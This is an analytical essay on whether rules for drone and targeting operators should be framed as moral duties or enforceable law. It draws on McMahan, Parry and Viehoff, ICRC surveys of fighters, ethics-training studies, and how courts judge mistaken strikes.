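After deciding what a rule will require, an officer still has to choose whether to present it as a moral duty or as enforceable law. The best-known philosophical argument about this choice starts from a soldier's false belief that their side is fighting for a just cause, a larger mistake than misidentifying a vehicle.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the law of war and the morality of war are different. In his view, a Polish man who enlists in 1939 to resist the German invasion keeps his right not to be killed, because people don't lose that right by defending themselves or others against an unjust attack. A German soldier who shoots him therefore does a grave wrong. Yet the law of war lets each of them shoot the other on the same terms.

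McMahan, in *Laws of War*, argues that the law should treat the two alike, at least for now. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Most soldiers believe that their side's cause is just, and those who are wrong believe it almost as often as those who are right.
2. Most soldiers who suspect that their cause is unjust will call it just and fight anyway, and nobody with authority corrects them.
3. So soldiers with an unjust cause will use any freedom that the law gives to soldiers with a just one.
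4. A law that gave the just side more freedom would therefore fail to restrain the unjust side.
5. The law should set the same rules for both sides, and a soldier's verdict on the war should make no difference to how the rules apply.

McMahan extends this argument to civilians. He doubts that morality always protects every civilian. Someone heavily responsible for an unjust war might be a permissible target if killing that person would help the just side more than attacking soldiers would. But he thinks a law that allowed such killings, even rarely, would be disastrous. Soldiers on the unjust side would also claim the exception, probably more often than soldiers on the just side, and both would overuse it.

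The short talk *Morality, Law, and the Relation Between Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello* (2006) argues that making it a crime to take part in an unjust war would deter few soldiers, since most think their war is just, and that trials run by the victor would probably turn into indiscriminate vengeance. A ban on attacking civilians avoids this problem because soldiers can obey it whatever they think of the war.

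McMahan's argument relies heavily on the first premise, which he asserts without survey evidence (the Red Cross studies in the next section bear on how fighters see their own side). He hopes that the second premise will one day be false. Ideally, he writes in *War Crimes and Immoral Action in War*, the law would criminalize all and only those acts that harm their victims and are seriously wrong. To move closer to this ideal, he proposes an impartial international court that would rule on whether a war is just, preferably during the war.

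### From the cause to the target

An operator at a screen is more likely to misjudge the person on it than to face a decision about the whole war, but much of McMahan's reasoning still applies. Operators who approve a strike usually believe that the target is lawful, and the mistaken ones may be as confident as the others. If a rule gives operators extra freedom to act against people who deserve it, they will also use that freedom against people they wrongly believe deserve it.

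Suppose an army bans strikes on civilians except those who are "liable", the philosophers' word for people who have lost their moral right not to be killed. Operators review 1,000 civilians, of whom 10 are liable because they pushed their country into an unjust war. Relying on their own judgement, the operators recognise 9 of the 10 but also misjudge 5 per cent of the other 990. They kill 9 liable people and about 50 others. A flat ban saves those 50 at the price of 9 strikes that morality might have allowed. (All these figures are invented.)

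An army could also choose a narrower exception. In *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, a reply to Haque's similar defence of the flat ban, Jonathan Parry and Daniel Viehoff suggest that soldiers on the just side might do better by following the ban except where a civilian's liability is relatively clear. If operators in the example acted only in clear cases, they might recognise 3 of the 10 liable civilians and misjudge 1 in 1,000 of the rest, killing about 3 liable people and 1 other. That looks far better than unrestricted judgement, though someone still has to justify the one death.

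But if a tenth of the operators treated every suspicion as a clear case, the expected toll would be 3.6 liable people and 5.8 others. The argument for a flat ban therefore depends heavily on how many operators would apply an exception too broadly, which researchers could measure.

A whole army can share a false belief about its cause, and the people around a soldier are unlikely to correct it. But a ground team can sometimes correct an operator's mistake about a target, such as a vehicle, within minutes. The officer who writes an operator's rule can therefore improve the operator's judgement instead of doing without it, an option that McMahan's legislator lacks.

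The other difference counts against relying on law alone. A law that applies equally to both sides spares soldiers from judging whether the war is just, but they still have to judge who is a fighter. Turning a certainty standard into law does not protect civilians when an operator honestly mistakes them for fighters. McMahan's reasoning better supports rules that operators can apply without judging the person at all, such as a ban on striking listed sites.

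### Whether a good rule has to be law

Haque argues that soldiers should obey the law because they will commit fewer wrongs, or less serious ones, than if they trust their own judgment. In Haque's view, they are bad at judging whether a particular person is liable to attack, and fear, hatred and bias make them worse at it. Parry and Viehoff answer that this is a reason to do what the rule requires, but that the reason doesn't depend on the rule being law. Even if no treaty protected civilians, a soldier who knew of these weaknesses would have the same reason to adopt a personal ban on attacking civilians.

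The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related objection to McMahan in *The Morality and Law of War*. He rejects a choice between an abstract morality that ignores what soldiers can know and a law that handles all the practical difficulties. People also need moral principles for acting when they are unsure. Haque's minimum standard of reasonable belief, from the previous section, is one example.

Making the duty legally binding might still add something. Parry and Viehoff point out that each side may spare the other's civilians in the hope that its enemy will do the same, and a public, binding rule makes this offer of mutual restraint easier to signal. This would also explain why both sides should have the same rule.

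Parry and Viehoff's example of an ambulance driver suggests a second advantage. Dean, the driver, gets overexcited at speed. He would be safest listening to soothing music, but he can't be bothered to put on his headphones. He will obey a radio controller, though, and her directions make him safer than his own judgement does. Parry and Viehoff conclude that Dean has no duty to obey her, since he has a better option, but that she is right to direct him, since he won't take it. An officer who writes rules is in the controller's position. Conscientious operators may not need the threat of punishment, but the officer is also writing rules for operators who won't make the effort to restrain themselves.

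The harder problem for the case for law is that the law permits some killings that McMahan considers seriously wrong, such as the German soldier's. He replies that permitting a wrong is very different from committing one, and that the permission may reduce rights violations overall. David Rodin, whose objection Lazar summarises, imagines a society that kills one member of an ethnic minority every year. Whenever the authorities prevent the killing, the majority murders more people. Legalising the annual killing would still seem outrageous. Lazar thinks this objection may succeed but that Rodin's alternative would fail, because a law that let soldiers kill only the liable would be either too complicated for courts to apply or too vague to guide anyone, and armies would ignore it.

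The legal permission doesn't settle what a soldier should do. As Lazar observes, a legislator can reason that people will fight unjust wars and that the law should limit the damage. A soldier who realises that the war is unjust can't reason the same way about their own future killings, and should stop fighting.

Soldiers also need to know what to do when law and morality conflict. According to Lazar, McMahan wants them to follow morality when it requires or forbids an act, but to follow the law when it forbids something that morality merely allows. Lazar finds this unstable because soldiers have to use their own moral judgement to tell when morality overrides the law, and the law was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. McMahan's other reason for obedience is that one breach encourages more. That reason doesn't apply when nobody will learn of the breach or the enemy can't retaliate,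 as may well be true of a drone strike in a remote valley.

Following a good rule doesn't remove every moral debt either. Parry and Viehoff compare two rescuers who can save only two of three swimmers because they don't know where a hidden sandbank lies. One is a passer-by who had no reason to know. The other is a lifeguard who skipped the training session about it, and she wrongs the swimmer who drowns even if she now does the best she can. By the same reasoning, an operator who skipped the briefing on the software's error rates may wrong a civilian whom the operator kills while following the rule to the letter. (Whether such an operator should face prosecution is a matter for a later section.)

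Olsthoorn also raises a psychological worry in *Ethics for Drone Operators*, warning that following rules can make it harder for soldiers to see the moral side of what they are doing and can lead them into "crimes of obedience". He retells a case that Peter Lee recorded from a British Reaper drone unit. On her first day supervising a crew, an acting sergeant correctly insisted, against everyone else present, that a supposed parcel on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a child.

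The law already protected the child, but the child was saved because somebody looked again and was willing to keep disagreeing with the others. The case shows that a rule about children doesn't help when a crew mistakes a child for a parcel. The others may simply have misread a poor image, so the case isn't evidence that obedience had dulled their perception.

### A lawful target that poses no danger

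The law is least helpful when a strike is legal but not needed. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but chose not to. The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories in a discussion of "naked soldiers".

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that better compliance with the law could make war worse in one respect. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so they can hold fire out of compassion, on principle or on a whim. An autonomous weapon with no person controlling the strike lacks that freedom. Even if it follows the law better than any soldier, which they grant for the sake of argument, it may attack every lawful target it finds. They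 also think that human dignity requires leaving the people under fire some hope that an enemy will relent.

They accept that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might outweigh this objection, and that designers could in principle build weapons that hold fire even when the law doesn't require it. But they see little sign that states plan to do so.

Suppose a drone operator sees a uniformed soldier washing clothes in a river, unarmed and alone, forty kilometres behind the front. On the usual reading of the law, the operator may kill him. The Red Cross argued in 2009 for a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but key states and commentators largely rejected it. Killing the soldier is therefore not an offence, so the threat of prosecution does not protect him.

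Commanders could protect unarmed soldiers far from the front by forbidding strikes on them, say beyond thirty kilometres, and punishing operators who disobey. Engineers could probably write much of that policy into an autonomous weapon, which weakens the argument that only a person can provide this kind of restraint. They would find it harder to encode Orwell's reason for not shooting an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, which was that the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. People drafting a policy are unlikely to anticipate a detail like that.

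A morally grounded rule could protect him too, if operators believe that they owe something to enemy soldiers. But the man may return to the front next week and kill someone, so sparing him can count as a missed threat even though he is harmless today. Soldiers who are free to act on their feelings may also act on anger. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this, and base their argument on the value of choice itself rather than on a prediction that people will be kinder than machines.

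They don't extend the argument directly to software that only advises. An operator who trusts the software's finding that the man is a lawful target can still decide not to kill him. Deferring to a machine about what the law allows is different from deferring to it about whether to strike. That distinction is sound, but it protects the man only if operators remember it with a list of targets in front of them. If they treat "lawful" as "approve", they never use their formal power to refuse.

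### Clear rules or trained virtues

Many armies try to produce this kind of restraint by training character. Soldiers learn courage, loyalty, honour and mercy by practising them and imitating people who have them. Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue*, questioned whether these virtues still matter when combat becomes a "desk job". Drone pilots thousands of kilometres away need no physical courage. They often decide as a team, so no single pilot may be in a position to show mercy. A figure on a screen also may not seem human enough to arouse mercy.

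The scholars Marcus Schulzke and Neil Renic favour a larger role for rules. In Schulzke's view, a clear rule reduces uncertainty, makes operators act alike, and lets supervisors assess an action without assessing anyone's character. It would be unfair to expect a soldier under fire to work through demanding rules, but a remote pilot has more time and can usually delay without personal danger.

In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) defend the virtues against all three. (Wood also argues for setting limits on weapons before launch.) They point out that soldiers have to interpret rules, and claim that rules are clear mainly where a person of good character would also find the answer obvious. If a rule gives a clear answer to a question that a person of good judgement would find difficult, they take that as a reason to distrust the rule.

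This reply works better against rules that need a great deal of interpretation, such as "Take all feasible precautions", than against rules that need almost none, such as "Do not strike until the ground team has reported". The second rule is clear even when the moral question is hard, and whoever wrote it may have chosen that wording because operators' judgement is unreliable in such cases. Following it still takes some judgement, because someone has to notice when the ground team's report makes no sense.

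Rebera and Wood's main example is Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee whom Ukrainian drones hunted through his trenches in 2023. He raised his hands and begged for his life. The drone pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and their officers conferred and ordered them to take him prisoner. One pilot said afterwards, "I still felt sorry for him". So operators can feel compassion for someone they see through a video link, contrary to Sparrow's fear. But the law already forbids attacks on people who clearly surrender, and an officer gave the order, so we can't tell from this case whether mercy alone would have saved Anitin.

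Training operators in virtue does not necessarily lead them to kill less. Rebera and Wood consider fleeing soldiers who haven't surrendered to be fair targets, and see no honour in letting a broken unit regroup and counterattack. An operator who shared their view might spare Anitin but shoot a man running away. An army that wants operators to spare harmless soldiers has to teach that restraint specifically.

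Olsthoorn would use both rules and virtues, and thinks that drone operators probably need virtues of restraint, such as wisdom and temperance, more than the traditional military ones. He also thinks that clear rules turn some dilemmas into "tests of integrity", in which operators know what is right and only have to resist pressure to do something else. He cites Michelle Schut's finding that soldiers without guidelines for morally critical situations experienced more dilemmas. This may raise their risk of moral injury, the lasting distress that can come from acting against one's conscience.

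The Reaper sergeant's case suggests how moral duty and enforceable law could work together. A rule that any crew member's doubt about a child stops the strike would have left her less alone when she took a stand, but it would still have depended on someone speaking up.

### What each position predicts

Most of these authors were arguing about what soldiers ought to do, not forecasting what they will do. Their reasoning nevertheless suggests predictions that could turn out false:

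| Position | What operators should do if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules should not depend on the operator's moral verdict (McMahan) | Given an exception for people who "deserve" it, operators convinced of their cause use it often and wrongly; under a flat ban, their conviction matters little | Convinced operators use the exception rarely and accurately |
| What a rule requires matters more than its legal status (Parry and Viehoff) | With the same wording and no penalty, operators make about the same errors whether they hear "duty" or "law" | The word "law" alone changes their decisions |
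| Legal rules work through mutual restraint (also Parry and Viehoff) | Operators hold back more when they see the enemy keeping the same rule | The enemy's conduct makes no difference |
| Obedience dulls moral attention (Olsthoorn) | Operators drilled only in compliance miss more dangers to civilians that the rule doesn't mention | They notice as many as operators with broader training |
| People use their freedom to spare lawful targets (Shany and Shereshevsky) | Operators who accept that a harmless soldier is a lawful target still refuse some of the strikes | They approve nearly all of them |
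| Remote operators need clear rules (Schulzke) | Operators trained on rules differ less from one another and make no more errors | They agree with one another but make more errors |
| Remote operators need virtues (Rebera and Wood) | Operators trained in virtues do better in situations that the rule's author didn't foresee | They do no better, or simply strike less across the board |

Olsthoorn thinks rules are mostly ineffective without witnesses. If that is true of punishable rules, operators would probably break them more often when they know nobody is recording the strike, but violations of a moral duty would probably increase less.

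The case of the man at the river would be a good test of whether punishment or moral duty restrains operators. Suppose one group learns the ban on striking unarmed soldiers far from the front as a punishable order, and another learns it as a duty they owe the man, with no penalty attached. If the first group spares him only when the recorder is on and the second spares him either way, then fear of punishment restrained the first group and conscience restrained the second. If both groups spare him equally often with the recorder off, the order's legal force added little to the rule itself.

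## Moral duty or enforceable law: what studies of soldiers found

Researchers don't appear to have compared a punishable order with a moral duty. A later section describes how to test this. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, mostly of soldiers and other fighters. No respondent was using AI to find or choose targets. The surveys recorded opinions, intentions and memories, and no researcher observed anyone deciding whether to strike.

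### The case for law, orders and punishment

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) teaches the law of war to fighters around the world. In the early 2000s it set out to learn why people who know the rules still break them. In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) reviewed the historical and psychological literature and reanalysed a 1999 survey of about 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones. They also questioned around a hundred current or former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. They asked what the fighters knew and thought of the law, whether they intended to obey it, and how they justified breaking it.

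People in every region accepted the general principles, for example that attacks must spare civilians. Agreement weakened when the questions became specific, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard call this a gap between "acknowledging" the law and "applying" it. They use "applying" to mean a stated intention to respect the law, so both measures are survey answers, and actual conduct could be even further from the principles.

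They explain the gap by moral disengagement, an idea from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Fighters keep their moral standards but find reasons why the standards don't cover what they are doing. They may see themselves as victims who have to strike first, or tell themselves that the cause is too important for scruples or that the enemy has already broken the rules. Euphemisms such as "dealing with a target" make disengagement easier, and so does distance, because someone who kills through a computer screen can more easily ignore the results. Fighters may also regard the people they harm as vermin, or as having brought it on themselves.

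Comrades and commanders make all this easier, because a fighter can share responsibility with the unit or pass it up to whoever is in charge. Explicit orders to commit crimes seem to cause fewer violations than the lack of a clear prohibition from those in authority.

The drift is gradual. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a fighter's house and then learns that a family next door died. The operator could conclude that the strike was a mistake, but deciding that the neighbours must have known who lived there is more comfortable. The next time neighbours appear on the screen, the operator has less reason to hold back, because restraint would mean admitting that the first family deserved better.

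Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard conclude that moral appeals are a weak defence against this process, because a fighter can reinterpret a value to permit a killing but can't make the killing legal by justifying it to himself. They therefore advised the ICRC to emphasise the law itself and spend less effort on the values behind it. Armies should train fighters in the rules, turn the rules into strict orders, and punish even minor disobedience before worse conduct starts to seem normal. Because this advice relies on orders and military discipline, it supports command policy as much as statutes.

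This advice sounds more certain than the evidence for it warrants. People who saw the rules as legal norms tolerated violations less, but they weren't randomly assigned to hear a legal or a moral message, so they may also have had better training or stricter commanders. The advice on orders and punishment is based on a theory about obedience and group pressure, not on a comparison of units that punished breaches with units that didn't.

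Some of the study's findings also complicate its conclusion. Fighters sometimes know that an act is illegal and still think it legitimate. Those who have already begun to justify themselves may use their knowledge of the law in bad faith to explain away excesses. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard accept that behaviour based on conviction lasts longer than behaviour under constraint, but they recommend constraint because they doubt that conviction survives in a fighting unit.

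The "red line" they want from the law is also clearer in a ban on striking listed sites than in a standard such as "reasonable certainty", which an operator can stretch without noticing.

A critic objected in 2015 that the study took too narrow a view of how law works. Interpreting the law can involve moral questions, and a soldier's professional identity and culture can support obedience to it. The objection applies to the rules that operators receive, many of which require them to judge what is feasible or excessive.

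McMahan, as discussed in the previous section, assumed that most soldiers believe their cause is just. The study also describes fighters who see themselves as victims with an honourable cause, which supports him, but it doesn't show how common the belief is or whether aggressors hold it as often as defenders. It more directly supports his fear about exceptions for guilty civilians. In some wars, fighters had replaced the distinction between civilians and combatants with one between the innocent and the guilty, and they counted people who helped the enemy as guilty, even those who had no choice.

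### Identity and the opinion of comrades

Fourteen years later, the ICRC published a second study with a different emphasis, *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018). It drew on eight case studies in five countries, covering the Australian and Philippine armies and six non-state armed groups. Its principal authors, Terry and McQuinn, explain the change of emphasis in a blog post, *Behind the scenes*. They write that restraint lasts longer when fighters have made it part of who they are than when it rests on the law.

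They still recommend building the law into the orders and training of armies with a clear chain of command, and they want to use values to strengthen the law's influence. In South Sudan, for instance, researchers found a suitable value in the wrestling rules of armed cattle-keepers, which held that women, children and old men were not worthy opponents. A humanitarian worker could argue that they should be kept out of a fight for the same reason. *This is who we are* (Trew, 2025) builds on the same study and starts from the point that there is one law but many motives for complying with it.

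To show that one kind of restraint is more durable than another, researchers would ideally follow the same fighters for years and see whose restraint lasted. The 2018 study was a two-year project that compared very different groups. Kaplan and Bell, who both contributed to the study, acknowledge in *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* that it doesn't fully control for other differences between the groups or their wars. The claim about durability is therefore plausible, but the study doesn't establish it as an experiment could.

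Identity also differs from a moral duty that carries no penalty. The Australian Army's official values, such as courage and respect, have clear implications for a soldier's career, according to The Cove, the army's professional development website. A soldier who says these values guide his conduct may be thinking partly of promotion. Loyalty to the group can also work against restraint. Hazing and sexual abuse have persisted in armed forces despite years of laws and disciplinary action, because informal norms in some units allowed them.

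The most useful part of the project for present purposes is a survey of more than 400 Australian soldiers, led by the researcher Andrew Bell. The soldiers read about an insurgency's top bomb-maker, who was staying for a while in a residential part of a medium-sized town. Killing him would make the region much safer, but the strike would probably also kill civilians despite every precaution. The soldiers had to say what they would recommend to their commander. Different groups received different extra information, and The Cove describes the results in words:

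| What the soldiers also learned | Support for the strike |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing further | Most were in favour |
| The unit's legal officer thought it would violate the law of war | Weaker |
| Most soldiers in the unit thought it unethical | Close to neutral |
| Both | Negative on balance, most noticeably among officers |

Kaplan and Bell call these survey experiments, which normally means that researchers assigned the versions at random. If they did, this is the only study of soldiers here that varied legal and moral information independently. Bell also varied the share of comrades who objected (25, 50 or 75 per cent) to see how many it took to change a soldier's mind.

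The pattern in the table could come from simply adding the separate effects of the law and the opinion of peers, although Terry and McQuinn write that influence soars when the two point the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support starts at 5.5 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. If the legal officer's advice lowers it by 1 and the comrades' opinion lowers it by 1.5, support falls to 4.5 with the advice alone, 4 with the opinion alone and 3 with both, which would match every row. An officer writing a rule would still want both, but shouldn't expect their combined effect to exceed the sum of their separate effects.

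The survey also does not cleanly compare law with morality, because the moral message came from a majority of the soldier's own unit and the legal message came from one lawyer. Soldiers may have responded to the ethics or to the prospect of disagreeing with their friends. A version in which one chaplain called the strike unethical, or in which most of the unit called it illegal, would help to separate these effects. No version mentioned punishment, so the legal message tested respect for a lawyer's judgement more than fear of prosecution. The survey measured attitudes, since the soldiers only gave a recommendation on paper.

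Who delivers the message also matters. Junior Australian soldiers were sceptical of abstract legal principles, especially when the enemy ignored them, and paid most attention to the example of junior non-commissioned officers, preferably ones who had seen combat. Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan* describes a "paradox of rank" in which these same junior leaders resist norms of restraint more than others do. A corporal could therefore quickly undo even an excellent rule that recruits had learned in the classroom.

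### Whether training changes conduct

Bell later studied whether more training in the law and ethics of war makes soldiers more protective of civilians, surveying 1,126 American officer trainees at either the beginning or the end of one of three programmes. West Point, the US Military Academy, trains cadets intensively for four years. The Reserve Officer Training Corps trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts three months. All three teach the same body of law and army values, but West Point spends many more hours on them.

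One question was whether trainees would risk members of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. New trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit first. Those finishing the two shorter programmes gave much the same answers, but those finishing at West Point leaned towards protecting civilians. Answers from a comparison group of civilian students didn't change during university, so growing older or getting a degree probably doesn't explain the shift at West Point.

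These results could have other explanations. Trainees weren't assigned to West Point at random, and cadets absorb much besides the law of war in their four years there. The survey also compared new trainees with different people who were about to finish, so the results may partly reflect who dropped out. It measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and because every programme taught law and ethics together, it can't separate their effects.

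Bell then asked US Army veterans about their time in Iraq and Afghanistan. They reported that leaders who had graduated from West Point enforced the law of war more than other leaders, but enforced other rules about equally. West Point graduates also seemed to emphasise ethics and civilian protection more, though the sample was too small to rule out chance for those two results.

The veterans also rated whether their leader had told them to protect civilians because of "who we are as American soldiers" or because it was right, and whether their unit had in fact made protecting civilians a priority. The two ratings were very strongly correlated, even after Bell accounted for the threat, the unit's discipline and morale, population density and the year of deployment. This is the closest his surveys come to measuring conduct. However, each veteran supplied both ratings from memory, and someone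 who is proud of a former unit may rate everything about it highly. Bell got similar answers to several related questions, but they came from the same people, so this does little to address the problem. The question about leaders also combined identity and moral duty, so it can't separate the two.

In late 2007 an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his whole division after surveys had shown that 13 or 14 per cent of soldiers admitted damaging civilians' property unnecessarily. The army psychiatrist Warner, with Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), followed one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*. Leaders at each level taught those directly below them, down to the most junior soldiers. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the leader covered the law of war and the Army Values, then showed short clips from films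 such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led a discussion of what the soldiers in them should have done.

The researchers compared anonymous surveys of two random samples from the brigade, one taken before the training and the other about three months after it:

| What soldiers reported | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
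| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of the unit mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Said members of the unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Did not know how to respond to an ethical situation | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
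| Would report a comrade for violating the rules of engagement | 37.3% | 62.0% |

Most of these changes are too large to be chance, but those for hitting or kicking and for ignoring the rules of engagement could be. The misconduct figures are better evidence of behavior than an attitude survey because soldiers reported what they had done. But they did so a few months after their own leaders had told them such conduct was wrong, so some may have behaved the same and admitted less.

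The whole brigade received the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Warner and colleagues argue that conduct would have worsened without the training, because soldiers see more combat as a deployment goes on and exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of mistreating civilians. Earlier surveys across Iraq had also shown no improvement in conduct over time.

Their own data suggest that some of the improvement may instead have come from less fighting. The questions about combat covered the whole deployment so far, while the later questions about misconduct covered only the latest three months. In the first sample, 50 per cent of soldiers had come under attack or ambush within three or four months of arriving. In the second sample, many months further into the deployment, the figure was 51 per cent. These were different soldiers, so the comparison is loose, but such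 a small rise is what one would expect if the later months had been quieter.

Even taken at face value, the results don't show whether legal or moral messages work better, because every soldier received both, along with a clear statement of what the unit's leaders expected. Warner and colleagues credit the leaders' discussions more than the films. That fits the Australian finding about who delivers the message and the warning in the 2004 study about superiors staying silent.

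### Legal content without the legal label

As the previous section described, Parry and Viehoff think that what a rule requires matters more than whether it is law. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (Dill and Schubiger, 2021) provides some relevant evidence, though its participants were 3,000 American adults, not soldiers. They read about a US invasion of an invented country called Esor. Some read that terrorists there were about to attack the United States, others that there was no sign of a threat, and the rest read nothing about whether there was a threat.

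They then chose between pairs of possible attacks. The researchers randomly varied the target, the attack's value to the war effort, the number of civilians it would kill, and how much those civilians were helping the enemy. This makes it possible to estimate how much each feature mattered on its own:

- An attack expected to kill about 2,000 civilians was 31 percentage points less likely to win a participant's support than one expected to kill two at most.
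- A crucial contribution to victory, compared with an insignificant one, added 20 points.
- Targeting a military commander instead of a civilian member of the government added about 8 points, and targeting a military power plant added 10.
- The civilians' contribution to the enemy's war made no clear difference, even if they worked in munitions factories. (When participants rated each attack separately, it added 2 points.)

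An imminent threat made people more willing to support the war but hardly changed how they weighed these features. In this respect their choices resembled the law of war more than the moral theory McMahan defends, under which a civilian who helps an unjust war may lose some protection. Yet neither the story about Esor nor the choices between attacks mentioned international law. When asked about the law of war at the end of the survey, two-thirds of participants said they had never heard of such rules or didn't know what they required.

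The result suggests that much of the law's content already seems right to people who don't know it is law. Most people who want fewer civilians to die probably think of that as a moral view, and Dill and Schubiger accept that it may be one, so the result doesn't show that law has more influence than morality. An instructor who presents distinction as a duty to civilians would be making a case that trainees are already inclined to accept.

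The label "legal" may still have some effect. Dill and Schubiger cite earlier experiments in which Americans supported a use of force more after learning that it was legal. That effect could be dangerous in an operations room, where the label might reassure an operator about an unnecessary strike. But the experiments measured public support for force, so they can't show how the label affects someone who must decide whether to approve a strike.

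Participants cared less about foreign civilians when American lives were at stake. In a second set of choices, they compared whole strategies for the war. The prospect of 20,000 American military deaths reduced support for a strategy about as much as three million civilian deaths in Esor, a ratio of roughly 150 to 1, although people don't respond to numbers this large in strict proportion.

### What may carry over to operators

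Concern for their comrades' safety is probably the biggest difference between the soldiers in these surveys and an operator at a distant screen. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, the full report on Bell's American research, lists protection of one's own forces among the values that compete with restraint. Even the shorter training programmes made officers more protective of civilians when the competing value was a military objective, but they had little effect when it was the unit's safety. An operator reviewing a list of names usually weighs civilian protection against a military objective, so modest training might have more effect on that operator than on an infantry lieutenant. The advantage would largely disappear when troops on the ground are under fire and asking for the strike.

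Comrades may have less influence as armies automate. In the Australian scenario, soldiers held back partly because they learned that others in the unit objected. When twenty people with Maven do the work of two thousand, fewer colleagues have looked at the target and can object. An army could compensate by showing operators the doubts of those who reviewed the file, such as "two of three analysts advised against", in the same window as the software's score.

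The 2004 study listed distance, screens and euphemism as aids to moral disengagement, so it should worry anyone who writes rules for operators. An operator can blame the system that nominated the target as well as the commander who gave the order. None of these surveys tested whether operators reason this way, so for now it is a guess based on how fighters have treated other kinds of authority.

A larger gap is that none of the studies measured how carefully people checked a target, or how many real threats the more restrained soldiers would have missed. The Australian soldiers knew for certain that their target was the bomb-maker and that civilians were likely to die, so they only had to decide whether to accept those deaths. An operator who mistakes drainpipes for rockets sees no conflict between the strike and either the law or conscience, and could approve it in good faith. A sense of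 duty or a fear of punishment can help that operator only by prompting another look at the lorry before approval.

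## Holding operators to account when they are mistaken

To enforce a rule, prosecutors can charge an operator with a war crime, or under military law with disobeying an order or neglecting a duty. Sometimes they can charge the commander too. Superiors can also impose an administrative penalty, such as a reprimand or removal from a post, without a trial. The operator's state of mind matters differently in each case, so an honest mistake that defeats a war-crimes charge may still end the operator's career.

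### What a prosecutor has to prove

An operator approves a strike on a lorry that seems to carry rockets. The load is drainpipes, and the two people in the cab are plumbers. Whether the operator has committed a crime depends mostly on the operator's state of mind:

| What the operator thought | Legal term | War crime at the International Criminal Court? | War crime under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach? | Offence under US military law? |
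| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew that they were civilians | Intent or knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspected it, and struck without checking | Recklessness | No | Yes, for attacks on civilians | Probably |
| Never considered it, though a careful operator would have | Negligence | No | No | Possibly |
| Made every required check and was still wrong | No fault | No | No | No |

The International Criminal Court has the narrowest standard. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires "intent and knowledge", and a factual mistake excuses a defendant if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) explains that an honest belief that the target isn't civilian defeats the charge, even if the belief is unreasonable. The treaty's drafters considered including recklessness but left it out.

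The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The trial judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but that negligence isn't enough. The Red Cross has taken the same view for decades. Hathaway and Khan think the Rome Statute is stricter because the International Criminal Court is a last resort for the gravest crimes, which leaves national courts free to try reckless killings. But the Yugoslavia tribunal also rejected recklessness as a basis for some murder charges.

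Military law covers more mistakes. An American service member commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty he or she knew about or should have known about. Disobedience can be simpler to prove, because what the operator believed about the lorry hardly matters. If the order was to wait for a ground team's report, the prosecutor has to show that the operator knew of the order and struck before the report arrived.

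In April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers who were holding a night firing exercise near Kandahar, and killed four of them. He thought they were shooting at him. A controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter but later dropped that charge, and in 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. His belief may well have been honest, but it didn't excuse his lack of discipline in the minutes before he dropped the bomb. (The dead were allied soldiers whose government held its own inquiry, which civilians in a war zone can rarely count on.)

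The bar for convicting commanders is lower in one respect. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that the commander "should have known" about, a standard close to negligence. But Heller points out in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that this applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, so a careless commander can escape this charge.

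Lawyers also use "command responsibility" more loosely, for a commander's continuing duties. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that these duties persist whatever the degree of autonomy. This is true of the duty to verify targets, but a continuing duty doesn't establish the underlying crime that command responsibility in the strict sense requires.

Administrative penalties can apply to someone who did not personally make the mistake. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently hits another ship. The Navy removes her from command anyway, because a captain has to build a crew that acts responsibly without her.

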